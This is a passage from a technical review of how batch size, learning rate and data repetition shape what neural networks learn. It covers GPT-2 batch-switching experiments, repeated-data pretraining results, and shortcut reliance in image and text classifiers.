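With repeated data, large batches improved faster at first but leveled off at a worse test result than small batches. With fresh data, the larger batch was ahead throughout training. It had processed more data by any given step, but in a single pass the extra data affects the weights only by making each gradient more precise. When the group plotted the ResNet results against the number of images instead of steps, large batches did worse, as the theory of the critical batch size predicts.

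A small amount of weight decay lowered the test loss on CIFAR-5m even with fresh images, so regularization can help when there is no fixed training set to overfit. Gradient noise did not have a similar benefit in these experiments.

The repeated-data runs followed the fresh-data runs closely for most of training before they leveled off, so repetition made little difference at first.

### Raising the batch size partway through

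The advantage of large batches in single-pass training is consistent with the golden path, but also with a fork where runs with less gradient noise find a better region than runs with more. To distinguish between the two, Vyas's group trained GPT-2 with batches of 64 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 131,000 tokens. After 2,880 steps, 60 percent of the way through training, they raised the batch size to 512 sequences, or about 1.05 million tokens, without changing the learning rate.

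After the batch size increased to 512 sequences, the loss fell sharply and quickly. It then followed nearly the same curve as a run that had used 512 sequences from the beginning, but some steps behind. In the corresponding ResNet experiment, the two curves matched without a lag. If the small batches had trapped the network in a worse region, raising the batch size should not have brought it back to the large-batch curve.

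The group also tried the reverse, cutting the GPT-2 batch from 512 sequences to 64 after 960 steps. The loss rose at once and then followed a shifted version of the small-batch curve. The model therefore lost some progress when the noise increased, but it kept learning.

Matching loss curves are only limited evidence that the networks learned the same thing, because smooth curves often look alike after a shift.

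### Comparing predictions at equal loss

Vyas's group compared the predictions themselves using the total variation distance. If one model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three possible next tokens and another assigns them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the distance is 0.1. The group averaged this distance over 32,000 sequences of C4 text and three pairs of random seeds, comparing models at the same loss.

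While a GPT-2 model was training with 64 sequences per batch, it differed more from a large-batch model than two large-batch models with different seeds differed from each other. This extra difference disappeared soon after the switch to 512 sequences per batch. The same happened with ResNet-18, including in runs that all started from identical weights.

This is the most direct evidence that batch size does not change what a network learns in a single pass, and it rests on much more than matching loss curves. But it applies only after the extra noise has gone. A developer who stopped training GPT-2 at 64 sequences per batch, with the learning rate still high, would have a measurably different model. Developers usually lower the learning rate at the end of training, which also reduces the noise, but the group's language-model runs kept the rate constant.

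The comparison also cannot rule out small or rare differences. If a larger batch changed the predictions on one token in 10,000 by 0.5, the average distance would rise by only 0.00005. The training and test text both came from C4, so requests unlike anything in C4 had little or no influence on the average.

Using the difference between seeds as the standard also hides consistent effects. Suppose batch size shifts every model in the same direction, by one fifth of the usual distance between seeds. If this shift and the seed difference are independent and combine like the sides of a right triangle, the total distance rises by only 2 percent, which an average over three pairs could easily miss. Models that differ only in seed can also behave very differently on unfamiliar inputs, as McCoy's BERT experiment showed, so two models can pass this test and still respond differently to an unusual request.

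Small scale is the other main limit. The language model had 124 million weights, and its largest batch was about a million tokens, while the DeepSeek models of 2026 used batches roughly 70 to 100 times as large.

### Tests on larger models

In *Fast Catch-Up, Late Switching*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the switching experiment on a 0.5-billion-weight model and on two mixture-of-experts models with 1 and 1.1 billion weights, trained on about 400 billion and 1 trillion tokens respectively. In one run they raised the batch size from 640 sequences to 1,280, then 1,920, then 2,560. Each time, the loss quickly fell to the curve of a model that had used the larger batch from the start. Unlike the GPT-2 curve, it matched that model's loss at the same step count, so starting with smaller batches had caused almost no lasting delay.

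They explain the effect with a formula for how far the loss is above its minimum. Let t be the number of steps times the learning rate η, and b(τ) the batch size in use at time τ. Up to constant factors, the excess loss is

$$t^{-s} + \eta\sigma^2\int_0^t \frac{K(t-\tau)}{b(\tau)}\,d\tau, \qquad K(u) = (u+1)^{-(2-1/\beta)}.$$

The first term is what the model would still have to learn if training had no noise, and it falls slowly for a hard task, where s is small. The second term adds up the noise from all earlier batches, and σ² is the noise in the data. K describes how the effect of old noise fades, and β measures how quickly the data's patterns decline in importance. Batch size appears only in the second term, so after a switch to a larger batch, the old noise fades and the model keeps everything it has learned.

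For a hard task, the noise fades much faster than the first term changes. With s = 0.4 and β = 2, a run that switches at time 10,000 takes roughly 1,600 units of time to catch up, ignoring constants, while the first term takes about another 10,000 to change much. For a fixed number of tokens, using small batches for most of training can therefore work better, because they allow more steps. In one of the group's experiments, the best time to switch was after about 70 percent of the tokens.

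The formula comes from linear regression, where there is one best solution and runs cannot diverge toward different ones. It therefore explains a rapid catch-up only if the two runs are assumed to share a path. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) studies networks with several layers but no nonlinear units, and finds that noisy and noiseless training can learn the same features in the same order. Its analysis ignores the finite length of each step, and it leaves open when the golden path holds in general. Wang's language-model experiments extend the loss evidence to models nearly ten times as large, but they do not repeat the comparison of output probabilities.

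Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining*, tested whether one model's loss exceeds another's by the same amount on every token, rather than comparing only their average losses. If the gap is constant, the same tokens are relatively easy or hard for both models, which differ only in overall skill. This was approximately true of models trained on the same text with six different optimizers. For models with 124 million weights, a measure of agreement with a maximum of 1 rose above 0.95 after 2,000 steps. Training on text from a different source could break the pattern.

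That result suggests that the data influences a model's relative strengths more than the details of optimization do, which indirectly supports the golden path. Extending it to batch size is an inference, because the main comparisons were between optimizers and architectures. High agreement also does not rule out differences on a few unusual passages, because the measure uses losses averaged over batches of text and some texts are harder than others for any model.

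### Equal loss with different abilities

Some comparisons based on a single number have been misleading. In *Nexus*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed an optimizer and produced models with nearly the same pretraining loss but different abilities. Their method takes several successive small steps, each on data from a randomly chosen source, and passes the total change in the weights to AdamW as if it were a gradient.

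The order of the steps has a second-order effect, as in the derivation by Smith and Dherin's group. Suppose training takes a plain gradient step of size γ on source i and one on source j, where g is a source's gradient and H its curvature. Averaging over both orders leaves an additional movement of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\gamma^2\left(H_j g_i + H_i g_j\right) = \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma^2\,\nabla\left(g_i \cdot g_j\right).$$

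This movement makes the two gradients point in more similar directions. The aim is a solution that works well for each source separately, rather than only for their average.

On a 3-billion-parameter model, the method changed the pretraining loss from 1.606 to 1.602, but accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 44 to 59 percent. The loss on the GSM8K answers fell only slightly, from 1.259 to 1.227. Accuracy dropped by 3 points on a set of hard science questions, but the average over eight benchmarks rose by 3.2 points. So pretraining can produce models with nearly equal loss but different skills, at least when developers deliberately steer it.

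Ordinary small-batch training also takes several steps where large-batch training takes one, so it could have a similar but weaker effect. Chen and colleagues compared batches of 128 and 256 sequences under AdamW and found only a mild small-batch bias at equal loss, mostly early in training. This twofold difference in batch size is too small to show what a hundredfold difference would do.

The OLMo runs in *Critical Batch Size Revisited* also fit the golden path imperfectly. Before the final stage of training, the large-batch run had a lower loss than the small-batch run on two collections of ordinary text, by about 0.009 and 0.008, but its loss on correct answers to test questions was 0.046 bits per byte higher. The gap on test questions shrank to 0.019 as the learning rate fell to zero. On the golden path, removing noise in this way should bring the models closer together. It did, but the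 remaining gap could be due to chance.

### Reading a billion tokens many times

The other half of the contrast is the claim that noise helps when data repeats. For language models, the evidence for this came from a small GPT-2 experiment in which the learning rate was not retuned. Min (2026) tested the claim more carefully in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, training models with 153 million, 474 million and 1.5 billion weights on a fixed pool of one billion tokens of filtered web text. For each model and batch size, Min tuned the learning rate, weight decay and number of passes over the data, then reported the lowest loss on separate validation text.

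Batch sizes ranged from 16 to 512 sequences for the largest model and from 32 to 512 for the other two. Each sequence had 4,096 tokens. For all three models, validation loss was a U-shaped function of batch size, with its minimum near 64 sequences, or about 262,000 tokens per batch.

| Model | Loss at 512 sequences | Loss at 64 sequences | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 153 million weights | 3.416 | 3.332 | 0.084 |
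| 474 million weights | 3.136 | 3.093 | 0.043 |
| 1.5 billion weights | 3.124 | 2.977 | 0.147 |

For the largest model, the difference of 0.147 means that the version trained with 64 sequences per batch assigned about 16 percent more probability to the correct next token, as a geometric average over the validation text. This difference is far larger than chance variation. When Min repeated several of these runs on three independently drawn pools, the standard deviation of the loss was at most 0.0032, and 64 sequences was the best batch size every time.

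For the same amount of computation, two scaling laws for single-pass training predict optimal batch sizes 2.9 and 4.7 times as large as the best one here.

The model also benefited from more passes over the data when the batch was smaller. At 512 sequences, the 1.5-billion-weight model reached its best validation loss after 8 passes, or about 3,800 steps. At 64 sequences, it kept improving for 20 passes, or about 76,000 steps. The training loss is important for interpreting this result because the two runs differed greatly in their number of updates as well as their noise.

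### Evidence for regularization

Early in training, the 1.5-billion-weight model had a higher training loss with 512 sequences per batch than with 64, because it had taken fewer steps. Later, the large-batch model's training loss fell below the small-batch model's, but its validation loss stayed higher and eventually began to rise. Too little training therefore cannot explain why it did worse on new text, since it fitted the repeated text better. Smith and De's CIFAR-10 networks showed the same pattern.

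The comparison between batches of 16 and 64 sequences complicates this account. The two models had similar training losses early on, but the one trained with 16 sequences later reached a lower training loss and a higher validation loss. If noisier gradients always prevented overfitting, the smallest batch should have overfitted least. Min attributes the difference to the smaller batch's additional steps, which kept improving the model's fit to the training text after they had stopped improving its predictions on new text. The U-shape would then reflect a balance between the regularizing effect of noise and the overfitting that extra steps allow.

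Tuning the learning rate for each batch size also meant that noise did not simply change in proportion to 1/B. The best learning rate at the end of the main runs was 0.0005 for batches of 32 sequences, 0.001 for 64 and 0.002 for 256. However, this tuning answers the usual objection that large batches do badly only because researchers gave them an unsuitable learning rate.

Two findings about explicit regularization further support the idea that its effects partly overlap with those of gradient noise. With 64 sequences per batch, the same weight decay remained best from the first pass to the last, whereas results with large batches depended more on tuning weight decay carefully. When Min added more regularization to the training recipe, the best batch size for the two smaller models rose from 64 to 128 sequences.

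Adding the missing noise to large-batch training, as researchers have done with image classifiers, would test more directly whether its absence causes overfitting. Min tried adding structured noise to the gradients, but repeated spikes made training unstable. Gradually shrinking the batch during training was stable enough to evaluate, but it did not improve the trade-off between training time and loss. The evidence that large-batch models overfit more is strong, and the missing noise is probably the cause, though that is less certain without a successful direct test.

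### Repacking the documents

Before training, developers usually join documents and cut the result into sequences of equal length. If they do this only once, each passage has the same neighboring text on every pass through the data. Min compared three ways of presenting repeated data to the 1.5-billion-weight model. The first kept the sequences, the batches and their order fixed. The second kept the sequences but shuffled them into new batches on each pass, as in the main experiment. The third shuffled the documents and packed them into new sequences on each pass.

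| Data on each pass | Best loss, 64 sequences | Best loss, 512 sequences | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same sequences and batches | 3.011 | 3.205 | 0.194 |
| Same sequences, new batches | 2.977 | 3.124 | 0.147 |
| New sequences and batches | 2.971 | 3.064 | 0.093 |

Repacking lowered the loss by 0.060 with large batches but only by 0.006 with small ones. It also raised the best number of passes from 8 to 24 with batches of 512 sequences. Repacking likely helps because memorizing an exact sequence is less useful when the documents appear in new combinations and at new positions. Large-batch training gains more because it has less gradient noise to prevent that memorization. Repacking recovered about 40 percent of the original 0.147 gap without adding text.

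Min then changed the embeddings, the tables that link tokens to the network's internal numbers. Using one table for both input and output and applying weight decay to it lowered the loss to 2.946 with batches of 64 sequences and 3.030 with batches of 512. Even with the full recipe, the large batch's loss stayed above the 2.977 that the small batch had reached without it.

### Benchmark results

Lower loss on ordinary web text does not necessarily mean better answers to questions, so Min also tested the models on eight benchmarks of commonsense and science knowledge. Models trained with very large batches did poorly, and those trained with intermediate batches tended to do best. The results were noisy, especially for accuracy, which counts only whether the model preferred the right answer. Curves based on the probability assigned to the right answers were smoother, and where they had a clear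 minimum, it was again near 64 sequences.

One experiment separated loss from benchmark accuracy. DiLoCo is a method in which several groups of processors each take many small-batch steps on their own copy of the model and then combine the changes. Min compared it with ordinary large-batch training for equal numbers of steps. The longest runs, of 5,722 steps each, gave these results:

| Training method | Validation loss | Accuracy on HellaSwag | Loss on HellaSwag answers (bits per byte) |
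|---|---|---|---|
| 512 sequences per batch | 3.091 | 40.71% | 0.8980 |
| 1,024 sequences per batch | 3.122 | 43.20% | 0.9042 |
| DiLoCo | 3.128 | 45.81% | 0.9029 |

HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most plausible continuation of a short description. The method with the worst validation loss had the best accuracy, and DiLoCo also led in accuracy at the three shorter training lengths. Yet the 512-sequence run assigned the highest probability to the correct continuations. Min considers the method promising but inconclusive. The three runs also differ in how often they repeated the data, so small-batch steps are not the only possible cause. Still, the results show that ranking models by validation loss alone can give the wrong order for a particular ability.

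### When unique text runs short

The supply of high-quality human writing grows slowly, and Min expects further scaling to require more repetition, which would make the single-pass results less relevant. Existing datasets also contain some repeats, because pages duplicate one another and developers include high-quality sources several times. Training can be close to single-pass for most of the text and repeated for a small part of it. Batch size would presumably matter most for what the model learns from the repeated text, but Min repeated the whole pool uniformly and did not test this.

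Earlier research found that repeated text is nearly as good as new text for about four passes. Min found that with larger batches, repeated and fresh data give similar results for more passes but fewer training steps.

With many repetitions, choosing the batch size well can be worth as much as a large amount of new text. With a tuned batch, repeated training on one billion tokens matched a single pass over roughly 16 billion tokens at 1,024 sequences per batch. Without tuning the batch, it matched only about 8 billion. The best batch also depends on the size of the pool and of the model. With N weights and D unique tokens, Min's fit gives

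$$B^{*} \approx 102\left(\frac{N}{10^9}\right)^{-0.136}\left(\frac{D}{10^9}\right)^{0.357} \text{ sequences.}$$

Ten times as much unique text therefore raises the best batch size by a factor of about 2.3. The fit uses only twelve observations and explains about 77 percent of their variation on a logarithmic scale.

Min applied these fits to a model with 70 billion weights and a pool of 10 trillion tokens. The projected optimum is 1,536 sequences per batch, or 6.3 million tokens, with 214 passes over the data. Training would take about 340 million steps and 22.6 years on roughly 6,100 of Nvidia's H100 processors. Min presents this as an illustration, since the pool is thousands of times larger than any tested. Still, the long training time shows why developers might not use the batch size that generalizes best.

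Larger batches help when training time is limited, because they process more text in the same number of steps. For the 1.5-billion-weight model, a large batch on 64 processors gave the lowest loss when there was time for only about 8,000 steps. With time for 32,000 steps, a small batch on 16 processors did better, so using the extra processors to enlarge the batch was worse than leaving them idle.

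The batches of around 100 million tokens in recent DeepSeek models are about 16 times the projected optimum for the 70-billion-weight example. In a single pass, the main known drawback of such a batch is that each token contributes less to learning. Min's results suggest that a model trained with such a batch for many passes over the same text would also memorize more and generalize worse, unless other regularization made up for the missing noise. Min measured only loss and benchmark performance, so it is unknown whether the extra memorization would affect how a model treats its users.

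## Image classifiers offered a shortcut

Researchers can find out which cue an image classifier relies on by planting an easy one in the training images, making a few images contradict it, and testing the network on images where the cue is useless. Melih Barsbey and colleagues at Imperial College London did this in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*. They mainly studied the learning rate but also varied the batch size.

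### The planted cues

Barsbey's group used three datasets made from familiar image collections:

| Dataset | Core feature | Shortcut | Training images that contradict the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Shape of a digit | Color of the digit | 2.5% |
| Double MNIST | Dim digit on the left | Bright digit on the right | 2.5% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | Object in a CIFAR-10 picture | MNIST digit shown with it | 10% |

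In the test images, the shortcut matches the label only by chance. With ten classes, a network that used only the shortcut would get about 10 percent right.

The group trained ResNet-18 classifiers at a constant learning rate until they classified every training image correctly, including the ones that contradict the shortcut. Accuracy on the test images still varied widely with the training settings:

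| Dataset | Test accuracy across batch sizes | Test accuracy across learning rates |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 68.4–90.3% | 68.3–91.5% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | 26.0–46.2% | 26.2–47.5% |
| Double MNIST | 85.4–96.6% | 85.4–95.6% |

The learning rate ranged from 0.001 to 0.25 (0.1 for Double MNIST), with 100 images per batch. The paper lists batch sizes of 0.01 to 0.3333. These are apparently values of 1/B, where B is the number of images per batch, because 0.01 would then match the group's standard batch size of 100. The batch sizes would therefore range from 3 to 100 images.

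Smaller batches seem to have done better, although this is inferred from the ranges. The lowest accuracies in the two columns are nearly the same. In the learning-rate experiments, accuracy rose with the rate, so the lowest accuracy came from a rate of 0.001 with 100 images per batch. If the batch-size experiments also used that rate, which would explain the match, then batches of 100 images gave about the lowest accuracy of any size tested. Small differences between the columns mean little, because a second set of learning-rate runs on Colored MNIST started at 72.3 percent, compared with 68.3 in the first.

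An ordinary test set would have hidden most of this effect. Suppose the best and worst Colored MNIST networks in the batch-size experiments both get every image right when color and digit agree. To reach 90.3 and 68.4 percent overall, they must get 89 and 65 percent of the images right where they disagree. On test images with the same mix as the training data, their accuracies would be 99.7 and 99.1 percent, a gap of 0.6 points instead of 22.

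These batches are far from very large. Keskar's group used 6,000 images for their large batch on MNIST, 60 times the largest batch here.

Training settings mattered more for higher-capacity networks. On Colored MNIST, changing the learning rate changed accuracy by about 3 percentage points for a fully connected network, 23 for ResNet-18 and 31 for ResNet-50. In a version of the stars-and-moons test where position contradicted shape in 10 percent of the training pictures, raising the learning rate increased a fully connected network's accuracy from 74 to 81 percent.

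The group also looked for natural shortcuts, ones nobody had planted, in ordinary CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images. Networks trained with low learning rates relied more on backgrounds and textures, and less on the outlines of objects, than those trained with high rates. If larger batches increase reliance on natural shortcuts as lower learning rates do, this could explain part of the accuracy that large batches lost in the earlier CIFAR experiments. These measurements don't show whether batch size has that effect.

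### How a few examples come to dominate

Barsbey and colleagues attribute the effect of the learning rate to the network's confidence. A network usually learns the easy cue first, so early in training it is right about examples where the cue agrees with the label and wrong about those where it contradicts the label. A high learning rate makes the weights grow quickly, which enlarges the scores, or logits, that the network converts into probabilities. The network then becomes more confident in all its answers, right or wrong. As confidence increases, the loss on right answers approaches zero, while the loss on wrong answers keeps rising.

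With two classes, suppose that the favored class leads the other by a margin of 1, and that growing weights multiply this margin by k. The losses are then

$$\ell_{\text{agreeing}} = \ln(1+e^{-k}), \qquad \ell_{\text{contradicting}} = \ln(1+e^{k}).$$

An update depends on the gradient of the loss, so the pull that each example exerts on its own scores is also relevant. It is proportional to the probability that the network gives to the wrong label, which makes the pull of a contradicting example e^k times as strong as that of an agreeing one. For 100 examples of which 2.5 percent contradict the shortcut, the averages are:

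| Scale k | Loss per agreeing example | Loss per contradicting example | Contradicting examples' share of the loss | Their share of the pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.313 | 1.313 | 10% | 7% |
| 3 | 0.049 | 3.049 | 62% | 34% |
| 5 | 0.007 | 5.007 | 95% | 79% |

As the network becomes more confident in the shortcut, training increasingly behaves as if the dataset contained many more counterexamples. A large update can then undo the network's reliance on the shortcut. In one Colored MNIST run, the group saw one unit's reliance on the shortcut grow and then drop sharply after a single large gradient. They argue that the pressure to abandon the shortcut is weaker at low learning rates, so the network can keep it and memorize the exceptions one by one.

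Across datasets, test accuracy correlated strongly with the peak share of the loss that came from contradicting examples during training. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because a high learning rate could raise both independently.

The calculation also doesn't explain why the learning rate should matter. If every step were tiny, a higher rate would only move the network faster along the same path, and the network would be equally confident at each point on it. The mechanism therefore requires either noise or steps large enough to leave the path. It operates early in training. When the group started CIFAR-10 training at a rate of 0.1 and later cut it to 0.001, the first 1,000 steps at the high rate gave almost the full benefit. Smith and De had likewise found that noise helps mainly near the beginning.

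### What each batch contains

Unlike the learning rate, batch size determines how evenly the counterexamples are spread over the updates. If 2.5 percent of examples contradict the shortcut, a random batch of 3 has a 93 percent chance (0.975³) of containing none of them, while a batch of 100 has only an 8 percent chance.

The husky example in *Deep Learning for Physicists* treats such absences as protection against linking dogs with snow. In Colored MNIST, however, smaller batches appear to have reduced reliance on the shortcut. The same reasoning predicts the opposite, because the rare images there contradict the shortcut and most small batches therefore reinforce it.

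A network can learn a shortcut even when the rare images that carry it are missing from most batches. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) added a fixed pattern to a few training images of one class, in training sets of 50,000 or 60,000 images. They then counted how often adding the pattern to a test image noticeably raised the predicted probability of that class. In many cases, one to three altered training images were enough to teach the association. Accuracy on unaltered test images hardly changed. With three altered images among 60,000 and batches of up to 2,000, at least nine in ten batches contain no altered image.

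The strength of the occasional correction better explains Colored MNIST. With a batch size of 3, about one update in 14 includes an example that contradicts the shortcut. At scale 1, that example supplies 58 percent of the pull in its batch, compared with an average of 7 percent for contradicting examples over the whole dataset. At given weights, the average update direction is the same for both batch sizes, but small-batch training alternates between many small pushes toward the shortcut and a few strong pushes away from it.

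In *Implicit Regularization of SGD Reduces Shortcut Learning*, Mirzaie, Alipanah and colleagues (2026) link this unevenness to the gradient penalty that Smith and Dherin's group derived. They prove for linear models that SGD suppresses reliance on a shortcut, and does so more strongly with higher learning rates and smaller batches. Full-batch gradient descent lacks this benefit and may even increase reliance on the shortcut.

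Papernotes, a website that summarizes research papers, describes the model behind the proof. Each input has two parts. The first equals the label y, which is 1 or −1. The second equals s·z, where z matches the label except in a fraction ρ of cases and s > 1 makes the shortcut larger than the core feature. A linear classifier gives these parts the weights w_y and w_z, and the loss is exponential. With u = s·w_z as the reliance on the shortcut, the average loss is

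$$L = e^{-w_y}\left[(1-\rho)e^{-u} + \rho e^{u}\right].$$

For any fixed w_y, this is lowest at

$$u = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}.$$

With ρ = 0.025, the best u is 1.83. The classifier uses the shortcut even though the core feature is never wrong, because the shortcut lowers the loss further on 97.5 percent of examples. At this value, each contradicting example pushes u down 39 times as hard as an agreeing example pushes it up, and the two groups balance only because agreeing examples are 39 times as common. Individual batches rarely balance, since a batch with no contradicting examples pushes u up and a batch with several pushes it down hard.

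Smith's formula penalizes this disagreement between batches. With one example per batch, the penalty is the average squared gradient of a single example. For a fixed w_y, this is smallest at u = 0.92, exactly half the reliance that minimizes the loss, so noise in this model weakens the shortcut but does not remove it. The full-batch penalty is the square of the average gradient, which is smallest at u = 1.83, where the loss is also smallest, so it does not reduce the reliance.

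*On the Potential of the Four-Point Model* (2025) uses the same framework to explain how quickly networks learn the core feature, and finds that small batches make them learn it faster.

### Coincidences in small batches

Small batches can also make irrelevant details look useful. In *Watch Out Your Album!*, Ju, Hua and colleagues (2025) studied two models that answer questions about images. They added invented usernames and ID numbers to some training images at random, so this text was unrelated to the answers. In a small batch, though, the text can match the answers by chance. If a batch has four yes-or-no questions and each image has a one-half chance of getting a name, the chance that names appear on exactly the "yes" images is 1 in 16. With 32 questions, it is about 1 in 4 billion.

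The group computed the gradient of each batch with and without the added names, then measured how closely the two gradients pointed in the same direction, where 100 means identical directions. The results for the model Qwen-VL were:

| Source of the images | Batch of 1 | Batch of 4 | Batch of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 92.0 | 95.2 | 96.7 |
| GQA | 91.4 | 96.2 | 97.0 |
| OCR-VQA | 88.8 | 93.4 | 95.1 |
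| TextVQA | 78.4 | 81.1 | 84.6 |
| VisualGenome | 89.0 | 92.0 | 92.2 |

The names changed the gradient more when the batch was smaller. Ju and colleagues conclude that small batches lead models to store accidental associations, and recommend larger batches.

The measurements do not establish this, because the group reset the model after every step. The table therefore describes single gradients, not what a model retains after training at each batch size. Accidental associations also tend to cancel over many batches. In the example with four questions, the names are just as likely to fall on exactly the "no" images. Almost any alteration would produce a similar pattern, because averaging over more examples shrinks any random part of the shift in each example's gradient. A fair test would apply an unrelated alteration, such as rotating the images, at every batch size.

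A separate experiment gives better evidence that the models memorize some of the irrelevant names. Before fine-tuning, a simple classifier using Qwen-VL's internal activity could distinguish the names used in training from similar new ones with 85.5 percent accuracy. After fine-tuning, its accuracy rose above 90 percent, although the model never produced the matching ID number when asked. The group did not repeat this test at different batch sizes.

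Ju's names don't help predict the answer, while Barsbey's shortcuts predict the label in at least 90 percent of the training data. Small batches could therefore weaken a common shortcut and still leave more traces of irrelevant detail. In a language model, weakening the shortcut would affect how the model responds to unfamiliar requests, while the extra traces would mainly affect privacy.

### Accuracy on the worst group

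A more realistic test divides the data into groups by label and shortcut, then measures accuracy on the group where the network does worst. In the Waterbirds dataset, for example, the label is whether a bird lives on land or water, and the shortcut is the background. Land birds pictured over water are rare in training, so a network that relies on the background misclassifies them.

According to Papernotes, Mirzaie's group trained image classifiers at six batch sizes and six learning rates. The summary gives the highest worst-group accuracy that any of the learning rates achieved at each batch size, with the shortcut wrong in 5 percent of training examples:

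| Dataset | 8 images | 16 images | 32 images | 64 images | 128 images | 256 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 67.5% | 68.4% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 66.0% | 64.7% |
| Domino | 59.3% | 56.3% | 49.4% | 51.9% | 50.0% | 43.4% |
| Waterbirds | 79.7% | 77.7% | 73.2% | 67.9% | 70.4% | 68.2% |
| CelebA | 46.0% | 51.9% | 45.3% | 40.5% | 44.3% | 45.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80.1% | 78.9% | 79.6% | 78.8% | 76.3% | 77.9% |

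The best result always came from a batch of 8 or 16 images, but the size of the advantage varied greatly. Between 8 and 256 images, accuracy fell by 15.9 points on Domino, which pairs two images as MNIST-CIFAR does, by 11.5 points on Waterbirds, and by 1 to 3 points on the other three datasets. Papernotes reports a difference of 11.4 points on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, but that is the gap between the highest and lowest of six results, which would be positive even if batch size had no effect. The CelebA results show no steady trend.

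Two language datasets tested whether the pattern extends to text. In Multi-NLI, a model judges whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, and negation words are a misleading sign of contradiction. In CivilComments, it identifies toxic comments, and mentions of a religion, race or other identity can mislead it. The learning rate was the same for every batch size:

| Batch size (examples) | Multi-NLI, worst group | Multi-NLI, overall | CivilComments, worst group | CivilComments, overall |
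|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 76.75% | 82.18% | 60.72% | 91.76% |
| 32 | 76.50% | 81.74% | 54.89% | 92.34% |
| 128 | 75.78% | 80.96% | 53.70% | 92.02% |
| 256 | 75.17% | 79.34% | not given | not given |

The Multi-NLI results are weak evidence of greater shortcut reliance. As batch size rose from 8 to 256 examples, overall accuracy fell by 2.8 points and worst-group accuracy by 1.6, so the larger batches may simply have trained the model less well. The CivilComments results fit greater shortcut reliance much better, because worst-group accuracy fell by 7 points between batch sizes of 8 and 128 while overall accuracy rose slightly. But because the learning rate was fixed, the larger batches had both a lower ratio of learning rate to batch size (η/B) and fewer updates per pass through the data, and either could explain the drop.

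In the image experiments too, batch size and learning rate affected worst-group accuracy more than overall accuracy. Worst-group accuracy was higher on all five image datasets when the estimated gradient penalty was lower. *The Silent Helper* (2025) also reports that strengthening SGD's implicit regularization improves worst-group accuracy by more than better overall generalization can explain. These results suggest that batch size can change which cue a classifier uses as well as its average performance.

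### Batch size, learning rate or number of steps

In Barsbey's experiments, reducing the batch from 100 images to 3 at a fixed learning rate multiplied both η/B and the number of updates per pass by 33. Changing the learning rate alone produced nearly the same range of accuracies, so much of the batch-size effect probably comes from η/B.

A lack of updates is a less likely explanation for the image results. Barsbey's group continued some Colored MNIST runs after the networks had reached perfect training accuracy, until the training loss fell below 0.00001. Test accuracy hardly changed at either low or high learning rates, so more training of the same kind did not stop the low-rate networks from relying on the shortcut. This check varied the learning rate, so extending it to batch size is an inference. It also does not apply to the language experiments, where the models may not have trained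 for as long.

If only the ratio of learning rate to batch size (η/B) mattered, a higher learning rate should compensate for a larger batch. In Mirzaie's experiments, larger batches did worse on Domino and Waterbirds even with the best of six learning rates. But keeping η/B constant when moving from 8 to 256 images would require a learning rate 32 times as high. If the six rates did not go that high, or training became unstable first, the larger batches never had the same noise as the smaller ones.

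The theory also gives batch size a role of its own. As Papernotes reports it, the proof limits how far SGD shifts the weight on the shortcut from its loss-minimizing value. Leaving out smaller terms, the shift is at most

$$\eta\sqrt{\rho(1-\rho)}\left(C_1 - \frac{C_2\,s}{B}\right),$$

where C₁ and C₂ are constants. When B is small enough, the bracket is negative and the proof guarantees less reliance on the shortcut. A higher learning rate then strengthens the guarantee. When B is large, the bracket is positive and the guarantee disappears. Multiplying η and B by the same factor keeps the helpful term constant but enlarges the harmful one, so two runs with the same η/B need not rely on the shortcut equally.

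Barsbey's measurements inside the networks are consistent with this. The group measured how selectively units respond to one class on test images where the shortcut is useless, and took selectivity as a sign that the units use the core feature. On Double MNIST, raising the learning rate increased this measure from 0.47 to 0.60. Across batch sizes it ranged from 0.38 to 0.47, never much above its value at the starting settings. Smaller batches seem to have raised accuracy without making individual units more selective, so raising the learning rate and shrinking the batch may produce somewhat different networks with similar accuracy.

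In *The Effect of SGD Batch Size on Autoencoder Learning*, Ghosh, Frei and colleagues (2025) study a network with a single unit that learns to reproduce its input. They prove that, at a constant learning rate, SGD reaches the lowest possible loss with any batch size, but the solution it finds depends on the batch size. Because the learning rate is constant, changing the batch size also changes η/B, so the proof does not separate their effects.

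Batch size therefore probably acts mainly through η/B as long as developers can raise the learning rate in proportion. Once they can't, larger batches are likely to increase reliance on shortcuts of this kind. Small batches don't reliably prevent it either. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that SGD with small random batches can still favor a shortcut when the core feature is a combination of inputs that are uninformative on their own. Even the best MNIST-CIFAR network in Barsbey's main experiments classified fewer than half of the test images correctly.

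The harm may level off as batch size grows. At a fixed learning rate, the variance penalty is proportional to 1/B, so going from 8 to 256 images removes 97 percent of it, and a batch of a million could remove only the remaining 3 percent. The Waterbirds results fit this, showing no further decline beyond a batch size of 64. A very large batch might therefore behave much like one of a few hundred, unless developers also raise the learning rate enough to make the harmful term significant.

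Repetition may matter as much as batch size. Barsbey's networks could keep the shortcut and still reach perfect training accuracy because they saw the images that contradicted it many times and could memorize them. Colored MNIST has about 1,500 such images among 60,000. In single-pass training, each of these images is new, so a network can classify it correctly only by using something that generalizes, such as the core feature. Large batches should therefore carry less risk of shortcut reliance in single-pass language-model pretraining than in fine-tuning that repeats a small dataset. This prediction is uncertain because Barsbey's main results and Mirzaie's theory concern plain SGD, not Adam.

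## Batch size under Adam and Muon

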